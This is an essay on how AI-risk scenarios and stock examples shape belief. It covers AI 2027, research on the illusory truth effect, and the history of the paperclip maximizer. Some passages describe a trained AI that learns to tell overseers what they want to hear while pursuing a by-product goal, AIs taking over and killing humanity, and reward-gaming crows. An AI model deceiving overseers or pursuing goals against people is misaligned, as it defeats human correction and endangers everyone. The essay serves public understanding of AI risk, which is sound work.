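One person who already took the risk seriously asked an online forum for example stories of about 500 words, because neither they nor their friends and colleagues could picture an AI catastrophe. Each story had to explain why people released the system, what went wrong, how it physically hurt anyone, why nobody could stop it and why careful designers had not foreseen it. One person replied that this was the wrong thing to try to work out, because a catastrophe would probably involve events that would not make an intelligible story.

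### *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to supply the missing detail is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland a forecaster with a strong record. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and make one another more capable. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Its details include an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026 and annual revenue of $35 billion for OpenBrain.

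Kokotajlo and colleagues went into this much detail partly because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". They tried to be concrete, "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". Writing out the whole course of events also made them notice questions they had missed and change their minds about how likely some developments were. Specific predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. The forecasters said they were aiming for accuracy, not persuasion, and that their forecast was much less certain after 2026. In an endorsement, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that nobody has a crystal ball but that such a scenario can help people notice important questions. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but called them "highly misleading" as the main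 way of estimating its probability.

In the race ending, the AIs kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026). That motive serves the same purpose as the businessman's reason for killing his employee. It explains why a machine would kill people, but it leaves out every catastrophe that happens for another reason. Readers who find the motive plausible will probably think extinction more likely, while those who find it absurd may think it less likely.

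People interested in AI risk knew about this problem long before *AI 2027*. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, retells the Istanbul experiment and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. Many readers still liked the detail in *AI 2027* when it appeared there. One praised its "quantitative hooks" but immediately disputed its claim that AI programmers were already as good as human professionals. On another forum, a member named Manuel called it the best-researched scenario they knew of and suggested sharing it with newcomers and sceptics.

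Other critics objected to how events unfold. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2025 that in the story the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. This imbalance resembles what Tversky and Kahneman called the fallacy of initiative. An expert quoted by the Irish Examiner thought people were beginning to realise how much "inertia in the real world" would delay complete social change. Both objections would apply to many fast scenarios, so they matter more than an objection to one of OpenBrain's revenue figures.

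Most of the trouble with *AI 2027* came from the date in its title. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. The difference is easy to miss. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, every other year less, and the whole period up to the end of 2027 a 35 per cent chance, then 2027 is their most likely year but their median is later. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but few people repeat subtitles.

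They have since moved their dates in both directions. Their main milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, which led to headlines about a delay. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought them forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because AI had been improving at programming faster than the two had expected. A commenter on the update noted that the forecasts now lay between the original ones and those of late 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three.

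Whether a scenario has failed depends on how one scores it. As a single prediction, *AI 2027* becomes false with its first wrong detail, as did Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. Alexander still considers it a remarkable success because it predicted the restrictions at all, along with other developments that few people expected. Scoring each claim separately is fairer, though people are more likely to hear about a scenario from 2021 if it turned out well.

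### Being vague or being specific

People who claim that a much more capable AI would defeat humanity, without describing how, often compare it to a chess grandmaster. A weak player will almost certainly fail to predict the grandmaster's winning moves but can still be confident of losing. By the same reasoning, nobody should have to describe how the AI would win. The comparison shows why an unconvincing scenario is weak evidence against the general claim. But the weak player's confidence comes from a long record of games between strong and weak players, and no such record exists for machines and humanity. The general claim therefore needs a separate argument for why AI would work against people and why they could not stop it.

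Defenders of specific scenarios can answer that critics cannot check a predicted outcome without a description of how it would come about. The disputes over *AI 2027* exposed assumptions about programming, data centres and defence, and its dates were specific enough that they needed revising. However, readers may remember only the date, or mistake one possible future for the predicted one. A disclaimer may not prevent this, since the students whom Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about the effects of publicity did no better than those who were not warned.

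When a critic finds a weak step, it helps to ask how many other scenarios depend on it. "Why wouldn't you just test the molecule?" is a good objection to the cancer drug story but doesn't apply to Turry. "Why wouldn't you just switch it off?" applies to almost every story on Kaufman's list, so if that objection is right, it lowers the probability of all of them. Writers who expect that question could answer it directly instead of adding detail to the story.

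## Repeating the same example

Anyone who follows the AI debate for a year or two will probably hear about the paperclip machine several times. Repeating the example adds no evidence, but it may still change what listeners believe.

Most research on repetition uses trivia. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements were plausible but obscure, such as that lithium is the lightest metal (true) and that the capybara is the largest marsupial (false, since it is a rodent). Participants grew more confident that the statements repeated in every session were true, whether or not they were, but not the statements that came up only once. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

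### Why familiar statements seem truer

A sentence is easier to read the second time. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that readers notice this ease but usually not its cause. True statements tend to be easier to take in because they fit with other things we know, so readers have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth, even when the ease comes only from repetition.

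Two other findings support this account. People rate statements as truer when the print is easier to read, even without repetition, and the effect of repetition can reverse if an experiment teaches people to associate ease with falsehood. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which analysed response times, found that people read repeated questions faster and leaned towards answering "true".

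A second theory is that a statement links ideas in memory and repetition strengthens the links. Someone who has often heard "AI" and "extinction" in the same sentence would then find it natural to connect the two. Both theories could be correct.

Trusting repeated statements can be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that when a source is generally truthful but sometimes makes mistakes, people form more accurate beliefs by trusting repeated statements more, because a mistake is less likely to come up twice. But this reasoning fails when everyone is retelling one story. Ten speakers who describe the paperclip machine have all taken it from Bostrom, and none has checked whether a real machine would behave that way.

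This kind of ease differs from the ease of thinking up examples, and the evidence for it is much better. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements truer than new ones, with an effect of 0.53. When people rated the same statement twice, they rated it truer the second time, with an effect of 0.39. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 after correcting for suspiciously large effects in small studies. The identifiable victim effect nearly disappeared under a similar correction.

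### The first repetition and the twentieth

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times in one sitting. A week later, participants rated how true these statements and new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6. The two experiments had 51 and 57 participants.

| Times seen the week before | First experiment | Second experiment |
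|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, seeing a statement once added 0.62 to its rating, and seeing it 26 more times added another 0.61. Beyond nine viewings, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Few people read the same sentence 27 times in an hour. Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, sent 435 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days, each containing a trivia statement. By the final survey, participants had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Their ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of views, $n$:

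$$\text{rating}(n) \approx \text{rating}(1) + 0.25 \times \log_2 n$$

Each doubling therefore adds about 0.25 points on a six-point scale. (The paper's text describes 0.25 as the increase per unit of the natural logarithm, but its statistical model treats each doubling as one step.) Going from one view to two adds 0.25, while going from 15 to 16 adds about 0.02. Going from one view to sixteen adds about a full point, slightly more than the average gap of 0.93 between ratings of true and false statements, so a false statement seen sixteen times seemed about as true as a true one seen once.

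Texts on consecutive days had the same effect as texts several days apart. But the consecutive ones were also the most recent, so their recency could have offset a benefit of spacing. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw a statement. The effect was still there after a month, though smaller.

### When repetition adds less

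Repetition increases belief in news headlines less than in trivia. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.17 for headlines and 0.41 for standard statements. They suggest that people may read social media posts more warily, and that researchers did not always choose headlines whose truth was uncertain. Some studies have found no reliable effect for headlines phrased as questions, so repeating "Could AI end humanity?" may increase belief less than repeating "AI could end humanity".

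Experiments have had mixed results on whether repetition makes absurd statements more believable. In one, people who had repeatedly read that the Earth is a perfect square still thought it false, but slightly less false than before. Others found no reliable change. Someone who finds the paperclip story ridiculous might find it slightly less so after hearing it several times, but repetition alone is unlikely to persuade them.

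How people first respond to a statement matters more. If they judge whether it is true, the later effect of repetition is only about 0.10, compared with 0.47 if they simply read it. A teacher could therefore ask the class whether they believe an AI example when introducing it, though this benefit seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements may be false made no detectable difference in Ye and colleagues' analysis.

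Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, found that participants underestimated how much repetition affects judgments of truth. In the largest of their three experiments, participants also expected repetition to influence other people more than themselves.

Repetition can help people who dismiss warnings about AI as well as people who give them. The climate study found that repeating sceptical claims made them more believable even to people who accepted climate science. Repetition should strengthen belief in "it only predicts the next word" as much as in "it could escape our control", and a writer who keeps quoting a slogan to rebut it is also repeating it.

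Unlike trivia statements, which are already true or false, warnings about AI are often predictions. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023), 32 young adults chose everyday events, such as a bike ride, that either fitted their plans for the next month or did not, and imagined each three times. The imagined events became more detailed, but people did not start to think them more likely. In a second experiment, belief did rise for events that people were initially unsure about. If forecasts about AI work in the same way, retelling a scenario would mostly affect people with no settled view. But people know far more about their own next month than about superintelligence, and the experiments did not involve other people's forecasts.

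### Truer but less shocking

Repetition seems to make wrongdoing more believable but less upsetting. In Pillai, Fazio and Effron's *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, 607 Americans received text messages over 15 days with headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. The headlines analysed were all false. Participants then rated eight headlines they had seen up to 16 times and eight new ones, on scales from 0 to 100. The repeated headlines scored 51.1 for truth, compared with 47.3 for the new ones, and 79.4 for how unethical the behaviour was, compared with 80.9.

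A fall of 1.4 points is tiny (0.12 standard deviations), about half the size of the fall in earlier laboratory experiments, and people still condemned the behaviour strongly. The effect itself seems fairly secure, because Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found it in seven experiments with 3,301 people, covering business misconduct and everyday wrongs. The registered report *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* found it again for spreading fake news.

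The likely cause is that people become less angry each time they read about the same act. In the text-message study, reduced anger accounted for about two-thirds of the fall, and seeing such behaviour as less unusual accounted for a smaller part. This mediation analysis has the same weakness as Ward's, but Effron's experiments provide stronger evidence, because telling participants to judge by reason instead of emotion removed the effect.

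Pillai and colleagues found no sign that people are angrier about a wrong when they think it really happened. If anything, believing a headline went with judging the act slightly less harshly. They speculate that people may look for excuses when a wrong seems real.

### When the audience notices the repetition

Advertisers say that an advertisement "wears in" while repetition still helps and "wears out" when further repetition does nothing or does harm. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend, who found that attitudes improved over about ten exposures and then declined. That figure may not carry over to AI, since people do not usually hear warnings about extinction during television programmes, as they do advertisements.

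Repetition can backfire sooner if it looks like a sales technique. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which Koch and Zerback inserted the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times into a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. Repetition alone made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them. They then trusted the founder less and rated the claim as less true, which hid the gain in believability.

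*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments that point the other way. Perhaps repetition makes a source seem reliable until the audience starts to wonder about the source's motives. If so, a campaigner who tells the same story in every interview is at greater risk of losing credibility than unconnected speakers who each tell it.

### Warnings when nothing happens

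A repeated warning can also lose credibility when the predicted event does not occur. The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricane evacuation orders in one summer and found that a false alarm had little influence on whether people left the next time.

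Some loss of confidence is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year and that there is no chance at all. After five years without one, their confidence in the first view should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^5}{0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5} \approx 37\%$$

If an audience is 50 per cent confident in a warning of a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, five years without one should lower their confidence only to about 49 per cent. Those years are even weaker evidence against a danger that depends on systems nobody has built yet. An audience that hears "AI could end humanity" for five years and then concludes that the speaker was wrong has treated a warning about a possibility as a prediction with a deadline.

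Weather warnings give a place and a time, so everyone can see when they fail. Most warnings about extinction give neither, which makes them less likely to fail visibly but also hard to test. A dated scenario such as *AI 2027* can fail more visibly. If its events have not happened by the end of 2027, people who have heard the title many times may regard the whole argument as refuted, regardless of its writers' median forecasts.

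The trivia research suggests that this sort of disappointment could leave people more skeptical of a claim than if they had never heard it. In seven comparisons that Ye and colleagues collected, people saw statements and learned some time later that they were false. They then rated those statements about 1.1 standard deviations less true than ones they had never seen. This is a large effect, but seven comparisons are not many, and learning that a claim about giraffes is false differs from watching a forecast fail.

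### Hearing about the AI agent twenty times

Suppose someone hears twenty times in two months, in much the same words, that an AI agent broke into a real company and deleted its records. The experiments described above used trivia, headlines and advertising rather than messages about AI, so what follows is inferred from them.

The person should become surer that the event happened, with most of the increase coming from the first few hearings. The rise might be about four points out of 100 on Pillai and colleagues' scale. Errors repeated in each version would also come to seem truer, such as the claim that the model was "trying to escape", for which Anthropic found no evidence. Experiments on repeating one sentence do not show that belief spreads to another, so the broader claim that humanity could lose control of AI would probably have to be repeated alongside the story to seem truer.

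Someone who keeps hearing the same example might judge the company that ran the test a little less harshly, by a point or two out of 100. The research concerns blame for wrongdoing, so it applies better to a careless company than to the paperclip machine, whose makers meant well. Fear of a future catastrophe may also fade with repetition, but that is a further guess. Pillai and colleagues expect that different accounts of the same wrong would similarly dull people's reactions, but they have not tested this.

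**Attention** will probably fall the most, although the evidence is indirect. Fazio and colleagues simulated memory on a computer and could reproduce their curve only by assuming that people store each repetition less faithfully than the one before, perhaps because they pay less attention. The researchers acknowledge that another mechanism might be responsible. Less attention does not necessarily mean less belief, since Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom during their hour-long sessions made the illusory truth effect stronger. Both text-message studies paid participants for every reply, whereas a reader who recognises the agent story from its headline can scroll past it, and will then miss anything new the article says about how the test went wrong.

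## Rotating examples and the case of the paperclip maximizer

People who hear one example repeatedly may stop paying attention to it, and they may also mistake its accidental details for the point. Rotation, which means illustrating the same point with several different examples, might remedy both problems. One reason to consider it is that writers on AI risk have used the paperclip maximizer for more than twenty years and still disagree about what it illustrates.

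### Who thought of the paperclips

The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed future technology. He wrote that hostile AI would disturb him less if he expected it to have any of the qualities under discussion besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems stupid only because people judge it with the whole of human morality. He did not present the paperclips as a new idea or explain how an AI might come to pursue them.

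Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and put it on his website within days. The paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters, including an informal experiment on whether a confined AI could persuade its keepers to release it, but credits nobody for the paperclips. The message appeared nearly five months before the paper, but Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, so the dates do not show who had the idea first. The two men knew each other's work, and one may have heard the idea from the other.

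Yudkowsky believes that the paperclip maximizer was his idea. He said so in a podcast interview with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, which his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message in which he remembered describing how people lose control of an AI's goal, and tiny molecules shaped like paperclips turn out to be the most efficient way to satisfy it. There is no public record of anyone finding the message.

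A LessWrong user later had the AI system Claude look into the question. Claude's report found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. It dated their first appearance on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded, to June 2004, but Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing about paperclips there on 15 February of that year. A search that missed this message could also have missed older ones, so March 2003 is only the earliest known date.

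In the February exchange, another member, Keith Henson, had suggested that an AI might consider what paperclips are for and switch to plastic ones or report covers. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" A mind that only wants paperclips has no interest in holding papers together. He added that people should not build a process that optimises for paperclips if they want anything else.

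### What the paperclips were meant to show

Bostrom uses the paperclips twice. They first appear in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, as an example of a completely arbitrary goal. He argues that a superintelligence could have such a goal as its only aim and resist any attempt to change it, so people should not expect an artificial mind to share human motives. He mentions the well-meaning programmers only later, and does not describe what they were trying to build. He then describes a subtler failure, in which the machine creates a world that people today might think desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

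Many readers took the lesson of the paperclip maximizer to be that an AI will do what its makers tell it to do, so they should choose its goal carefully. Researchers use the term outer misalignment for cases where people specify the wrong goal and the system pursues it. In inner misalignment, people specify a reasonable goal, but training produces a system that pursues something else.

Yudkowsky says that he meant inner misalignment. In the longest version of his story, a company tries to train a research AI, perhaps only to obey people safely, and seems to succeed. The engineers fix the misbehaviour they notice, but less visible problems survive. Eventually the system understands people well enough to predict what they want to hear, and it appears to settle into good behaviour. The company then makes it more powerful. Its final goal grows out of some by-product of training, such as a counter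 that once recorded rewards on a computer chip. Although nobody in the story wanted paperclips, the most efficient way to satisfy that goal might happen to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like one.

The two lessons call for different remedies. If the danger is a badly chosen goal, engineers can reduce it by choosing a better one. But if training can produce a goal that nobody chose, even a perfect choice is not enough. A reader who knows only the lesson about instructions would probably advise engineers to choose their instructions more carefully.

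It is harder to establish that Yudkowsky had inner misalignment in mind from the start. His 2003 remark does not specify where the AI's goal came from. In his 2004 message he warns people not to build a paperclip optimiser, which sounds like a warning about a deliberate choice. He publicly explained the inner misalignment meaning in December 2018. His memory may still be right, since the message he remembers may be lost, but someone who read only the surviving messages could hardly have known that they were about training.

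### How a factory got into the story

In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the paperclip maximizer. In the popular version, the first powerful AI appears in a paperclip factory and mechanically follows its orders, making far more paperclips than its owners wanted. He meant that if humanity hands the future to just any superintelligence, the outcome it most prefers may be almost worthless, even to someone with a very broad view of what could be valuable.

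The popular version of the paperclip maximizer differs from the one in Bostrom's paper, where nobody orders the machine to make paperclips and the "paperclip manufacturing facilities" appear only at the end, when the machine converts the Earth into them. Later writers moved the factory to the beginning. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on Bostrom prepared for print in 2025, starts the AI with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, then quotes Bostrom on the consequences. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, kept closer to Bostrom's first use of the example. Chen said he wanted to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence, particularly the habit of picturing it as a clever human.

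Details also move from one version to another. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026) credits Bostrom's 2003 paper with an AI given the goal of maximising paperclips, which uses up human beings because they are made of useful atoms. The detail about atoms is not in the paper, but it resembles a line that Yudkowsky made famous, which writers often quote alongside the example.

The factory probably appeared because readers wonder why anyone would build a machine devoted to paperclips, and a manufacturer who sells them is the most natural explanation. This explanation makes the story more coherent, as the businessman's motive did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, but it also changes the lesson.

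Yudkowsky's complaint surprised some well-read people. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a question on LessWrong, points out that the example is everywhere, including in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and on the website that published the Turry story. The educator Rob Miles has a version about a machine that collects stamps. One person replied that the popular reading is still useful if people take it to be about precision, since an AI that does exactly what people say will exploit any gap between what they say and what they want. Another wondered why Yudkowsky had waited about a decade to object if almost everyone had misunderstood a metaphor he thought so important.

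Others criticised the example itself. One respondent argued that nobody will ever train a paperclip maximizer, and that people who rightly dismiss the scenario may then dismiss AI risk too. Another thought the machine's real fault was that its main goals left out avoiding harm to people, obeying them and shutting down on request, and that any machine without those goals would have the same fault, whatever it made.

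### From paperclips to squiggles

By April 2023, editors of the wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, had renamed the entry on the paperclip maximizer. In *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon describe an AI that values something people would consider nearly worthless, such as the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. They write that paperclips had seemed a good example because nobody was likely to build such a machine, and because paperclips arouse less emotion than curing cancer or winning wars. But because paperclips are useful, readers could suppose that somebody had asked for them, which they would not suppose about molecular squiggles.

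The editors revised the history as well as the name. Earlier versions, which Greenblatt, Arnold and colleagues edited, credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky's message on the Extropians list. The editors also stopped stating as fact that inner misalignment was the original lesson and instead wrote that Yudkowsky has since said it was, which fits the evidence better.

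Critics of the new name, "squiggle maximizer", argued that it merged two separate ideas. They said that a literal paperclip maximizer, as most people understand it, is not a squiggle maximizer, and that the history of a phrase does not decide what it means now. One critic thought the popular story was good for newcomers, even though nobody believes events would unfold exactly that way. The same critic understood squiggles as a more specific theory of what an AI would do after killing everybody, and had seen no argument for it.

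Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that small squiggles are a reasonable guess, because an AI that scores one point for each object of a certain kind can score more points by making the objects as small as possible. Asked for a rough probability, he suggested that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences might spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said that he had never considered the question before and that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also said that the size is unimportant, since squiggles of nickel as large as a solar system would be just as worthless.

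The new name therefore replaces one misleading detail with another, since a reader might now believe that the theory depends on microscopic objects. A reader might also ask what a squiggle is, whereas everyone can picture a paperclip. And because the squiggle is still a single stock example, someone who hears only about squiggles still cannot tell which details matter.

### Why errors might cancel

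A LessWrong member who was frustrated with the constant use of paperclips proposed a different solution, which was to explain an idea with several metaphors. The member compared this to checking a copied long number by reading it backwards, since someone who rereads it in the same order can easily miss the same mistake again. Each metaphor may mislead listeners, but in a different direction, so the errors tend to cancel and the intended meaning remains. The member thought the story about the factory would have been less likely to spread if people had found many ways to make the original point.

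Each example has some features that are part of the point and others that only serve the story. A listener who knows only the paperclip maximizer cannot tell whether the point involves factories, office supplies, a single goal, or a machine that is indifferent to people. With a second example, the listener can discard whatever the two do not share.

Suppose that a certain incidental feature appears in a fraction $q$ of all the examples that a speaker might use, and that the speaker picks $n$ of them at random. The chance that the feature appears in every one, and so still looks essential, is

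$$q^n$$

If half of the available examples have the feature, the chance that a speaker uses only examples with it is 50 per cent with one example, 25 per cent with two and about 6 per cent with four. But if every available example has it, $q = 1$ and the chance stays at 100 per cent however many the speaker uses.

Four of the scenarios that Kaufman collected in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, and found hard to believe, show the difficulty.

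| Feature | Paperclips | Digits of pi | Turry | Cancer drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's goal | Make as many paperclips as possible | Calculate as many digits as possible | Write and test as many notes as possible, and keep improving | Reduce the incidence of cancer |
| Where the goal comes from | A programming mistake, or no explanation | No explanation | The company sets it | The company assigns it |
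| Value of the goal to people | Small | Very small | Commercial | Great |
| What the AI makes | Paperclip factories | Computers | Paper, pens and copies of itself | A medicine with a hidden poison |
| Why people die | The AI converts the whole Earth | They might interfere | The story does not explain | Dead people cannot develop cancer |
| Speed | Not stated | Not stated | Extinction within a day | Years of normal use, then sudden death |
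| Number of goals | One | One | One | One |
| How the AI pursues the goal | Literally, without limit | Literally, without limit | Literally, without limit | Literally, without limit |

A listener who hears all four examples can see that the risk does not depend on factories or office supplies. The digits of pi example shows that the machine need not manufacture goods. The cancer drug example shows that the goal need not be trivial, and that an AI could harm people for reasons other than getting raw materials.

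The last two rows never vary. After four examples, the listener may be more certain that an AI catastrophe requires a machine with one goal that fits in a sentence and that the machine follows literally. In Yudkowsky's view this is the misunderstanding, and rotating among these four would strengthen it. The other examples that Multicore and colleagues list would not help. One is an AI that turns all available matter into computers to work on the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. Another is an AI that measures human happiness by counting smiles, so it rearranges people's faces or fills the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. Miles's stamp collector has the same features.

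### Examples that differ where it matters

A better set would include at least one case in which training rather than an instruction produces the behaviour. Writers on AI risk often use human evolution for this purpose. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the people it produced enjoy sex and use contraception, even though they had no order to take too literally.

McDonald, in *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, proposes the example of the crows of Puy du Fou, a theme park in France. Staff taught six captive rooks to pick up litter and drop it into a box that released a treat. The system largely worked, but the birds sometimes dropped in pieces of wood instead and tried to collect the treat. The staff wanted a clean park, but their system rewarded the birds for putting objects in a box.

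McDonald chose birds because a newcomer who assumes that intelligence brings morality with it may think the paperclip machine has simply turned evil. Nobody expects a crow to understand why people dislike litter, so nobody blames it, and the listener can see that the people who designed the reward are responsible for the gap between what they wanted and what they got. McDonald presents the crows as a companion to the paperclip example, not a replacement, since crows are not superintelligent and putting a piece of wood in a box does not cause a catastrophe.

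The crow example would not settle the argument over the two lessons. The box could not distinguish wood from litter, so the reward itself was faulty, which makes the example closer to a badly specified goal than to an alien goal that emerges despite a good one. Evolution illustrates the latter better, though some people object that natural selection has no intentions and so cannot be disappointed.

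Rotating examples also has a danger that the original argument leaves out. Listeners drop whatever varies between examples, and that may include something the speaker needs them to keep. The staff at Puy du Fou could change the box or retire the birds. If a teacher uses the crows alongside the paperclips, students may conclude that people's ability to intervene is an incidental detail. But the paperclip story is an example of existential risk because people permanently lose control. So a teacher has to decide beforehand which features are essential, hold those constant, and vary the others. The scale of the harm could vary in a lesson only about how rewards go wrong, but not in one about extinction.

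### Research on learning from several examples

The best-known evidence that two examples teach more than one comes from *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983). Participants tried to solve a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue in its way, and a weaker ray will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before trying the puzzle, participants read a story with the same structure, such as one about a general who cannot send an entire army down one mined road and so sends small groups along many roads to meet at a fortress.

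Few people used the story to solve the puzzle unless the researchers hinted that it was relevant. Gick and Holyoak tried having people summarise the story, stating its general principle, and adding a diagram, but none of this helped much when there was only one story. When people read two such stories and described what they had in common, many worked out the principle, and those who described it best were the most likely to solve the puzzle. The stated principle and the diagram also helped considerably when there were two stories.

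People who hear the paperclip story followed by its moral are like the participants who were given one story and a stated principle. They may not absorb the moral until they have another case to connect it to. But participants in the successful experiments were actively comparing the stories. Someone who hears about paperclips in March and crows in October, from different people, is unlikely to compare them unprompted. The study therefore supports placing examples side by side more than using a new one each time.

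Varied examples can also make a general claim more convincing. In *Category-Based Induction*, Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990) gave people arguments about unfamiliar properties of animals. People thought that a fact about hippopotamuses and hamsters was better evidence about all mammals than the same fact about hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses. Osherson and colleagues explained this by coverage, which measures how well the examples represent the whole category. For a category with $m$ members, it is

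$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \; \text{similarity}(\text{example}_i, \text{member}_j)$$

The measure is the average, across all members of the category, of each member's similarity to its closest example. Adding hamsters to hippopotamuses raises the average because hamsters resemble many small mammals that hippopotamuses do not, whereas adding rhinoceroses raises it little.

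The same calculation could apply to someone deciding whether a danger concerns AI in general. Suppose they think of factory robots, chatbots, research systems and military systems, and judge the paperclip maximizer's similarity to them as 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 (all similarities here are invented). Its coverage is 0.45. Turry, a robot with an arm, might score 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and adding it raises the coverage only to about 0.48. Adding a chatbot case that scored 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 instead would raise it to about 0.63. This fits the small effect that Hadjichristidis and colleagues found for varied lists of examples.

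Convincing people that a danger is general is different from helping them understand it, and not everyone finds diverse evidence more convincing. López, Atran and colleagues (1997) found that Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala, who knew local animals well, showed no such preference. They tended to reason about how a disease might pass between species. People who know a lot about AI may likewise care less about how varied the examples are than about whether each one describes a mechanism that could work.

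Research on how people learn categories suggests that varied examples slow learning at first but help people handle new cases. In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Posner and Keele (1968) taught people to sort patterns of dots that were distorted versions of a few hidden originals. People who trained on more heavily distorted patterns took longer to learn but did better at sorting new patterns that were more distorted still. A review by Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), *How Variability Shapes Learning and Generalization*, found a similar trade-off in many kinds of learning, from language to motor skills, though variety did not help in every case. Someone with two minutes to explain AI risk may therefore do best with one example, while someone with a term of lessons has time to use several.

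Advertisers have studied variety as a way to keep audiences interested in a campaign for longer. Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990) distinguished cosmetic variation, which changes the pictures or layout but not the argument, from substantive variation, which changes the arguments. Cosmetic variation worked better on people with little reason to think about the product, and substantive variation worked better on people with more reason to. By this standard, the paperclips, the digits of pi and Turry are largely cosmetic variations on one argument. Switching among them might keep casual readers interested, but people already thinking hard about AI would need an example that adds a new argument.

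No experiment on messages about AI seems to have compared rotating examples with repeating one. Ward's team gave each participant a single story, and Hoes and Gilardi had no group that saw the same headline five times.

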